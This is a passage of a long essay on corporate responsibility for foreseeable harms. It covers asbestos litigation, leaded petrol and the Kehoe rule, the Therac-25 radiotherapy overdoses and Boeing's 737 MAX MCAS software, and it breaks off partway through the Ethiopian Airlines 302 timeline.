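The lawsuits made company records public and won money for many people who would otherwise have received little. They probably also helped drive asbestos out of American products. Consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973, the year of the Borel decision, and fell below 5,000 tonnes within thirty years. Workplace limits, which began in the early 1970s, and public fear of the material also contributed to the decline.

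A general ban took much longer. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided Borel, overturned most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to stop using it. In June 2025 it told a court that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan the next month. The ban does not remove the asbestos already in buildings, so repair and demolition workers can still breathe it in.

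Liability did a poor job of directing money to the sickest people. By the 1990s most new claimants did not have cancer, and some had scarring on an X-ray but no disability. Their claims used up money that people with mesothelioma would later need. Many victims could not claim at all. Some had died before anyone connected their illness with asbestos, and others could not prove whose product they had used. The manufacturers' own factory workers had breathed some of the heaviest dust, but they generally could not sue their employer because American workers' compensation laws limited them to smaller fixed payments.

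The people who had concealed the danger largely escaped the consequences. Simpson died long before the main wave of lawsuits, and investors who had bought Johns-Manville shares decades after the 1935 letters bore most of the losses from the company's bankruptcy.

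## Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is motor fuel containing a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that makes engines run more smoothly. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect in December 1921, and the fuel went on sale in the United States in February 1923. By then several scientists had warned the company about lead poisoning, and the US Public Health Service had asked about it. More warnings soon appeared in newspapers and at a government conference. The makers kept selling the fuel for decades, and courts held almost none of them liable for the harm it did.

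### Why the companies chose lead

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work from the same fuel. But if the mixture becomes too hot, some of it explodes before the flame arrives, which drivers hear as a knock. Knocking wastes power and can damage the engine. Tetraethyl lead prevents knocking by breaking up in the heat into tiny particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause the early explosion. Two to four grams per gallon were enough. Lead left in the engine would have fouled it, so the makers added other chemicals to carry it out through the exhaust.

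Thomas Midgley, who led the research, knew other ways to prevent engine knock. In 1921 he drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, and told engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that a blend with 10 to 20 per cent ethanol prevented knock as well as lead did. But the lead needed to treat a gallon cost about a penny, and General Motors could control its use through patents, whereas anyone could distil alcohol. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded fuel could take a fifth of the market and, at three cents a gallon, earn about $36 million a year. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive. DuPont, which owned part of General Motors, manufactured much of it.

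Alcohol had drawbacks as an alternative to lead. Midgley's figures imply a market of about six billion gallons of petrol a year, so a 10 per cent blend for every car would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol annually. He put the price of alcohol at two dollars a gallon in 1921, though Ford reported 10 to 20 cents a few years later. Benzene, another additive that prevented knock, turned out to cause cancer. A company could reasonably have preferred lead if lead had been safe. But Midgley had no excuse for telling chemists in April 1925 that lead was the only material available.

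### The warnings and the workers' deaths

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked Pierre du Pont, the chairman of General Motors, whether anyone had considered the danger to the public, noting that small daily doses of lead build up in the body. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began about a month later.

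Workers making the additive started to die in the autumn of 1923. The worst accident happened in the last week of October 1924 at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, where men hallucinated and became so violent that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, record that five of the plant's 49 workers died and 35 others had severe symptoms. A speaker at the 1925 conference put the deaths at all the plants at 11, while Kovarik's later count is at least 19.

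A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane because they worked too hard. Midgley blamed their carelessness and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters. The demonstration proved little, because lead builds up in the body over time. Midgley should have known this, since he had spent a long holiday in Florida the previous year recovering from lead poisoning.

The companies said publicly that they could not have foreseen the injuries. The symptoms were unlike those of ordinary lead poisoning, but seven workers had already died at the Dayton and DuPont plants. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway a month before the accident had found its precautions "grossly inadequate". According to an internal DuPont history that Kovarik quotes, all three companies already knew the additive was extremely hazardous. A grand jury investigated the deaths but ended its work in February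 1925 without bringing charges.

The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal tests that seemed to show the fuel was safe for public use. General Motors had paid for the tests under a contract that by then let the Ethyl Corporation approve any papers before publication. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

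### The conference of May 1925

Several cities and states had banned leaded petrol by the time Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, compared lead to the serious infectious diseases of the day. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reports his speech from the month before, in which he predicted the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Hamilton granted that a factory could control its own conditions, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

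Most of the public health experts present wanted firmer evidence before banning the fuel. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisonings. This argument was weak because lead can poison slowly, so, as with asbestos, an early absence of illness was little evidence of safety. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation.

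The company suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months it examined 252 men in Ohio, including 134 who drove cars on leaded petrol or worked in garages and filling stations that handled it. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's use.

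One member estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test which suggested that most of the lead stayed in the engine. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained at least 65 times that amount of lead.

The committee knew its evidence was thin. It warned that wider use and longer exposure might lead to chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for more research. Its decision is defensible as an interim judgment, but the government never funded the follow-up studies that were supposed to test it.

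### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical adviser, told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it actually endangered the public. People now call this the Kehoe rule, under which a product stays on the market until someone proves that it does harm. DuPont made much the same pledge about CFCs fifty years later.

The rule is partly defensible, because nobody can prove that a product is completely harmless, and Henderson's demand for such proof would have kept many useful products off the market. But waiting for proof of harm is reasonable only if someone independent is looking for the harm and it can be undone once found. For about forty years, the industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol, and lead damages children's brains permanently.

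Much of that research came from a laboratory Kehoe directed at the University of Cincinnati, founded with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that having lead in the body did not show poisoning. Critics pointed out that the second group had probably breathed the fumes too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. He concluded that lead in the body was natural, that people excreted it about as fast as they absorbed it, and that it did no harm below a certain level.

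The funding could distort the evidence even if Kehoe was honest. He mostly studied whether lead made adults visibly ill, and nobody paid a rival laboratory to study what smaller amounts did to children. The government also made criticism harder. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop disparaging Ethyl's petrol, which the commission called "entirely safe" for motorists and the public.

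### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth. Lead from the air, his clothes and even his hair kept getting into the samples, and the unusually strict methods he developed to keep it out let him measure quantities that other laboratories could not. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* dates the wide availability of such measurements to the late 1960s and early 1970s, which partly excuses Kehoe's earlier mistakes.

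Patterson then compared modern lead levels with earlier ones. Greenland's ice forms in layers that can be dated, and the recent layers held far more lead than the old ones. He also examined ancient mummies and tuna from the deep Pacific. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Mexican farmers Kehoe had used for comparison therefore did not have natural lead levels either. In a 1965 article, Patterson proposed calling modern lead levels "typical" instead of "normal", because everyone might have too much.

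The measurements showed that the lead came from pollution, but not how it affected health. Patterson went beyond them when he wrote that Americans were suffering chronic harm from lead. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

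### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency proposed limits on lead in 1972, though according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the limits. The final rules of 1973 required refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to half a gram a gallon over five years, and Ethyl, DuPont and others sued.

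Ethyl Corporation and its fellow challengers at first won their case against the Environmental Protection Agency. The first panel of judges required proof that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court reversed that decision five to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a town can be in danger from a hurricane that never arrives, so a law against endangering people allows the government to act before anyone is hurt. He added that danger depends on the likelihood and severity of a harm, so a less likely harm can justify action if it would be more severe.

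This resembles the second Wagon Mound case, except that Wright had to decide only whether the EPA had the power to act and a rational basis for doing so, not whether anyone should pay. He didn't rule on what the companies should have known in 1923, and he wrote that people had only recently begun to appreciate the danger of changing the environment without regulation. Kovarik learned from one of the lawyers involved that none of them had known about the public argument of the 1920s, so the harm could look unforeseen to them simply because the people who foresaw it had been forgotten.

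Three years after the judgment, Herbert Needleman reported stronger evidence. He had measured lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests. Meanwhile, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half between 1976 and 1980, and average blood lead fell by 37 per cent. This was partly because of the health rules and partly because car makers had begun fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if lead coats them.

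### The end of leaded petrol and the damage it did

The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 points each on average. They took blood lead levels from national surveys that began in 1976 and inferred earlier levels from sales of leaded petrol, so the figures for people born before the surveys are uncertain. They multiplied the number of people born each year by the IQ loss that other studies had linked to those levels. The total includes the effects of lead from paint, pipes and food, so it overstates the damage from petrol alone.

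### Why the fuel makers hardly paid

Someone who grew up beside a busy road in 1970 may have lost several IQ points, but cannot show what they would have scored without lead. They would also have to show that enough of the lead came from petrol. Wright called lead in the blood "essentially fungible", meaning that its source makes no difference once it is there. The EPA could regulate petrol because it added to the total, but a claimant usually has to connect a particular defendant's product with a particular injury. This was easier for asbestos victims, because asbestosis has only one cause and an insulator could often remember whose products he had used.

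Few companies made the additive, but this problem remained. American courts have sometimes divided damages among manufacturers by market share, but that helps only claimants who can show that the product caused their injury. The fuel makers could also cite the 1926 committee as evidence that the government had accepted the risk.

Individual claims against the makers of lead paint usually failed too, so ten Californian cities and counties sued for public nuisance instead, a claim governments can bring over something that threatens the health of a whole community. Because they asked for money to remove the danger from homes, they didn't have to prove that any particular child was injured. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion because they had promoted lead paint for use indoors while knowing its dangers. An appeal court limited the order to houses built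 before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Inspectors can still find old paint on walls, but lead from exhaust has mixed with soil and dust that also contain lead from paint. This makes a similar claim against a fuel company much harder. Even the paint claim depended on where the governments sued, since Rhode Island's highest court had rejected one in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint.

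### Midgley's two inventions

Midgley also helped to invent CFC refrigerants, and General Motors and DuPont backed both products. The main difference at launch was that they had been warned about leaded petrol. Before it went on sale, Clark had described how the lead would reach the public, and doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Nobody gave a comparable warning about CFCs in 1930. Midgley's public demonstrations also differed, since inhaling CFC-12 at least addressed the danger that chemists then worried about.

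Slow lead poisoning of the public was foreseeable, and it is the kind of harm that occurred. The companies could fairly say in 1923 that nobody had measured the effect of small doses of lead on children's intelligence, but that describes the harm too narrowly. Midgley therefore deserves blame for putting lead in petrol but very little for inventing CFCs, although people often condemn him for both because both did enormous damage.

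## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications from the radiation. AECL apparently did not know about the two programming errors that caused at least three of the overdoses. But it had relied on software to keep patients safe, left out hardware safeguards that its earlier machines had, and repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

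Most of what the public knows about the overdoses comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, a lawyer studying under her. They worked from lawsuits, letters and government files, and could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

### The machine and its predecessors

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons, which can treat a tumour near the skin directly. To reach a deeper tumour, the machine fires the electrons at a target that turns them into X-rays, which pass through a filter that evens out the dose. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment. If the machine fires that current at a patient without the target and filter in the way, the patient receives a huge overdose.

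The Therac-25's turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. One position held the target and filter, and another held magnets that spread the weaker electron beam to a safe concentration. A third held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off in that position.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both were based on older accelerators that could run without a computer, and both kept the usual hardware interlocks, which block the beam if something is out of place. The Therac-25 relied on software for many of these checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, adapting the Therac-6 program, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

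At least one of the fatal errors was also in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same error that had killed patients on the Therac-25, but the older machine's interlocks kept the beam off. The Therac-20's good safety record was therefore evidence that its interlocks worked, but little evidence that its software was safe.

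### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, mostly from later simulations, and hospitals that simulated the faults got very different results.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
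| 26 July 1985 | Ontario Cancer Foundation, Hamilton | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima Valley Memorial, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Brain damage; died three weeks later |
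| 17 January 1987 | Yakima Valley Memorial, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed that the patient had received 6 units of the 202 requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Harmless stoppages were common, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she normally did, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to look for help. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see him.

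The hospital should have repaired its monitors, but the operator deserves little blame. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The display misled her, though the software did not override her commands the way the Boeing 737 MAX's software later overrode its pilots.

### The editing error

Both Tyler patients needed electron treatment. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit and quickly corrected it. The overdose then happened as follows:

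1. The operator entered "x" and moved down to the bottom of the screen. The program took the prescription as complete and began setting up the strong X-ray beam.
2. Setting the magnets that bend the beam took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first short delay.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom.
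4. A separate part of the program, running at the same time, read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. No check compared the beam settings with the turntable. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned on a beam meant for X-rays with no target or filter in its path.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. The fault appeared only when an operator edited quickly, and operators became quicker with practice. A tester working carefully through the screens could easily have missed it.

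### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine was being prepared, the program repeated a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, another routine had to check the turntable before the beam could come on. But AECL's programmer had stored the counter in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so on every 256th pass the program skipped the check.

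The operator gave the command exactly when the counter reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path instead of the target. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one to it.

Nobody knows which errors caused the first three overdoses. Leveson and Turner report speculation that the Hamilton accident had the same cause as this one.

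### Why AECL thought an overdose was impossible

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram used to trace possible accidents back to their causes and estimate how likely those causes are. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any that remained out of the analysis. The analysis did include computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random interference, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. AECL did not explain where this number came from. Three years later, software errors mixed up the two modes twice in three weeks at one hospital.

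Tim Still, the physicist at Kennestone, asked AECL soon after the first accident whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued that November, but AECL still did not investigate.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the failure and admitted to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". It still redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the change made the machine at least "five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times) safer. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached this figure by multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of other safeguards, a calculation that again left out the software.

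Partly because of this claim, hospital staff did not recognize the next accident. The first Yakima patient developed a striped burn, and the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement. When the hospital asked AECL, the company replied in February 1986 with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton seven months earlier. The first Tyler overdose happened less than four weeks after that letter.

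AECL had also received good advice about hardware. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical sensor, to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not agree to install one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to end a treatment completely. AECL instead reduced how many times an operator could press the key to continue, from five to three.

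### How Fritz Hager reproduced the fault

AECL sent two engineers to Tyler after the first accident there. They tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL also told him it knew of no other overdoses. The engineers suggested that the patient might have received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. The second patient there received his overdose four days later.

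Hager immediately took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and together they repeated her steps until the message appeared. They discovered that the fault depended on the speed of editing. Hager practised until he could produce it at will, then measured the dose. His first reading was only about 804 rads because the beam had overwhelmed his instrument too. After he adjusted the instrument, it measured over 4,000 rads.

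An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault. Hager told him he needed to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

Hager found the fault within days, without access to the program's code. AECL could have done the same after the first Tyler accident by asking the operator to repeat what she had typed, but it treated reports of overdoses as mistakes. Hager's success doesn't show that AECL could have found the error before it sold the machine, when it had no accident to reconstruct.

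### Regulators and settlements

In a letter dated 15 April 1986, AECL told its customers to remove the "up" key used for editing and tape its switch open. The FDA rejected this letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the agency declared the machine defective and required a plan to correct it. When the Therac-25's users met that summer, they complained that AECL told them too little. An AECL representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours.

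The plan was still under review when the second Yakima patient received his overdose. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until August. An FDA official wrote that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced the software had no other dangerous errors. The final plan therefore added hardware, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software.

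Regulators were slow partly because they knew so little. American hospitals did not have to report such injuries until Congress changed the law in 1990. The FDA also changed its reporting rules for radiation equipment, according to *Therac-25*, a case study from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas.

Victims or their families sued over several of the accidents, and the known cases ended in settlements. In one case the lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. The AECL employees who did testify could not describe his training or experience. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later version of her account, that nobody officially investigated the accidents. No inquiry like Lord Cohen's into the Comet took place, and there was no public finding that any individual was at fault.

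The settlements also left open whether strict product liability applied to software. Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*, wrote that courts had yet to apply it. They noted that American law judged design defects by a standard based on negligence but applied strict liability to manufacturing defects. A coding error fits neither category neatly, because the program differs from what the programmer meant to write, as with a manufacturing defect, but every copy has the same error, as with a design defect.

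### Blaming the bug

Leveson and Turner thought it misleading, even dangerous, to blame the overdoses on a software error alone. AECL could correct each error as it appeared, but "there will always be another bug". If software errors were the whole explanation, preventing accidents would require either perfect software, which nobody can write, or keeping computers out of dangerous machines. On their view, a single programmer's mistake should never have been enough to kill a patient, and they criticised the missing interlocks, the poor software engineering, the unrealistic risk estimates and the lack of any procedure for following up reports.

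They also said they did not want to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum objected to this reticence in 1994. She agreed that the causes were complex but denied that this made the overdoses accidents for which nobody had to answer. Her article describes four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, including the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. If everyone expects software to fail, people start to see an injury caused by a bug as unavoidable and stop asking who could have prevented it.

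Nissenbaum was concerned with accountability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes from legal liability to pay compensation. The distinction matters in the Therac-25 case because the settlements compensated victims, but at least one also ended an attempt to find out how AECL had produced the software.

The two positions can be combined. Leveson and Turner treated bugs as inevitable to argue for other safeguards, not to excuse anyone who left those safeguards out. Someone at AECL decided that the Therac-25 could do without interlocks that the Therac-20 had. Others approved the safety analysis and assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible. All of them could reasonably have been asked to explain themselves, even if nobody could have expected the programmer to find every error. Nissenbaum is right that Leveson and Turner's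 account supports more criticism of AECL than they made.

### An unforeseen fault of a foreseeable kind

There is no good evidence that AECL knew about either error before that error injured someone. Its quality manager testified that two clinics had found a problem with the "up" key in 1985, in a mode used for servicing, and that AECL thought it had fixed the problem. Nobody has established whether this problem was related to the Tyler accidents. Ordinary testing would probably not have found the two errors. Ed Miller of the FDA pointed out that both required an operator to act within a very short time, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident.

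But AECL could foresee that its software would contain some dangerous error. Its 1983 analysis mentioned "residual software errors" but left them out. It could also foresee the harm, since a basic purpose of the interlocks on earlier machines was to stop a beam of the wrong strength from reaching a patient. The software was a known source of danger, like the paraffin lamp in the Edinburgh case.

The machine's long record of normal treatments did not show that it was safe. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* lists mistaking reliability for safety among the causes of the accidents. The Tyler machine was fairly reliable, having treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. It was still unsafe, because a rare error could kill a patient and nothing independent of the software would stop the beam.

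AECL's excuse therefore fails even by the lenient standard of ordinary good practice that cleared de Havilland. Hardware interlocks were standard in the industry, and AECL had fitted them to its previous model. Its best defence is that other companies were also starting to replace hardware safeguards with software, and that medical accelerators had an excellent safety record, although that record came largely from machines with hardware safeguards.

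This reasoning does not make programmers negligent for every bug. Nearly all complex software contains errors, and a company that sells a word processor can reasonably accept that a few users will lose a document. Under the test in the second Wagon Mound case, AECL could not reasonably accept the risk of errors in the Therac-25, because the machine could deliver a fatal dose in less than a second and a sensor on the turntable would have cost little by comparison.

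## The Boeing 737 MAX and the software pilots were not told about

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard both planes. Each time, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Its engineers had discussed this danger years earlier, so the company could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. Boeing argued at first that trained pilots should have coped.

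### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. To make room, it mounted the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. As test pilots approached that point, the control column resisted their pull less smoothly than the rules required. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, and when those didn't solve the problem, it chose a software fix.

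MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots trim the aircraft by tilting this wing slightly, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column to stay level. When the angle-of-attack sensor gave too high a reading, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds, then started again if the reading was still too high.

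The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. At first a faulty sensor could not trigger MCAS alone, because the system also required unusually high g-forces. It could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at low speed without the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took just over nine seconds, and two in a row would tilt the stabiliser about as far nose-down as it could go.

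### What Boeing knew before the first crash

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of Boeing's internal records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but its most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and engineering documents.

Aircraft designers classify each failure by how bad its effects could be. A "major" failure reduces the margin of safety, while a "catastrophic" one can destroy the aircraft. The rules do not allow a design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so the rules did not require a second sensor.

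That classification assumed that pilots would react quickly, and Boeing's records gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time. But in November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing recorded this in successive versions of an internal document from 2015 to 2018 but never gave it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because no rule specifically required it to. One slow reaction does not disprove the four-second figure, but Boeing knew from the test what could happen if an airline pilot reacted slowly, as some would.

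In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to trim, and the same engineer raised the matter again. A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety problem, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage this with familiar techniques.

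Angle-of-attack sensors were not especially reliable. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but in 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the first crash.

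Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. A contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX by $1 million if pilots needed such training. Employees met in 2013 to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system.

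On 30 March 2016 senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS. Hours later Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. But in messages that November, quoted in The Phnom Penh Post, he wrote that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the official list of differences between the MAX and the previous 737.

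### Lion Air 610 and the decision to keep flying

The day before the Indonesian crash, a mechanic fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

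Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly trimmed it back up before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 6 November Boeing issued a bulletin warning that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. Boeing told pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electrical power. The FAA made the instructions compulsory the next day. Neither the bulletin nor the FAA's order mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

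In early December the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft would crash over the fleet's lifetime. The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft flying for decades and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA did not publish the estimate, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

If those 15 crashes are spread evenly over about 45 years, the estimate implies roughly a 1 per cent chance of another crash during the next five months, when only about 300 aircraft were flying. This figure depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The new instructions would probably help, but if they left one crew in ten unable to cope, the risk would be ten times the FAA's estimate. The authorities also had less excuse than those who let the Comet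 return to service between its crashes, because they already knew how the software had brought the aircraft down.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302, minute by minute

Ethiopian investigators published the flight recorder's data in a preliminary report in April 2019. All times are local:

- **8:38.** Just after take-off the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning of a stall, and kept shaking almost until the end.
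- **8:39.** The pilots engaged the autopilot, which kept MCAS inactive. They retracted the flaps, and seconds later the autopilot disconnected.
- **8:40.** MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and an alarm warned that the aircraft was sinking. The pilots trimmed back only slightly. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and they corrected part of that movement too. The first officer then suggested cutting the stabiliser's power, and the captain agreed. MCAS gave a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.
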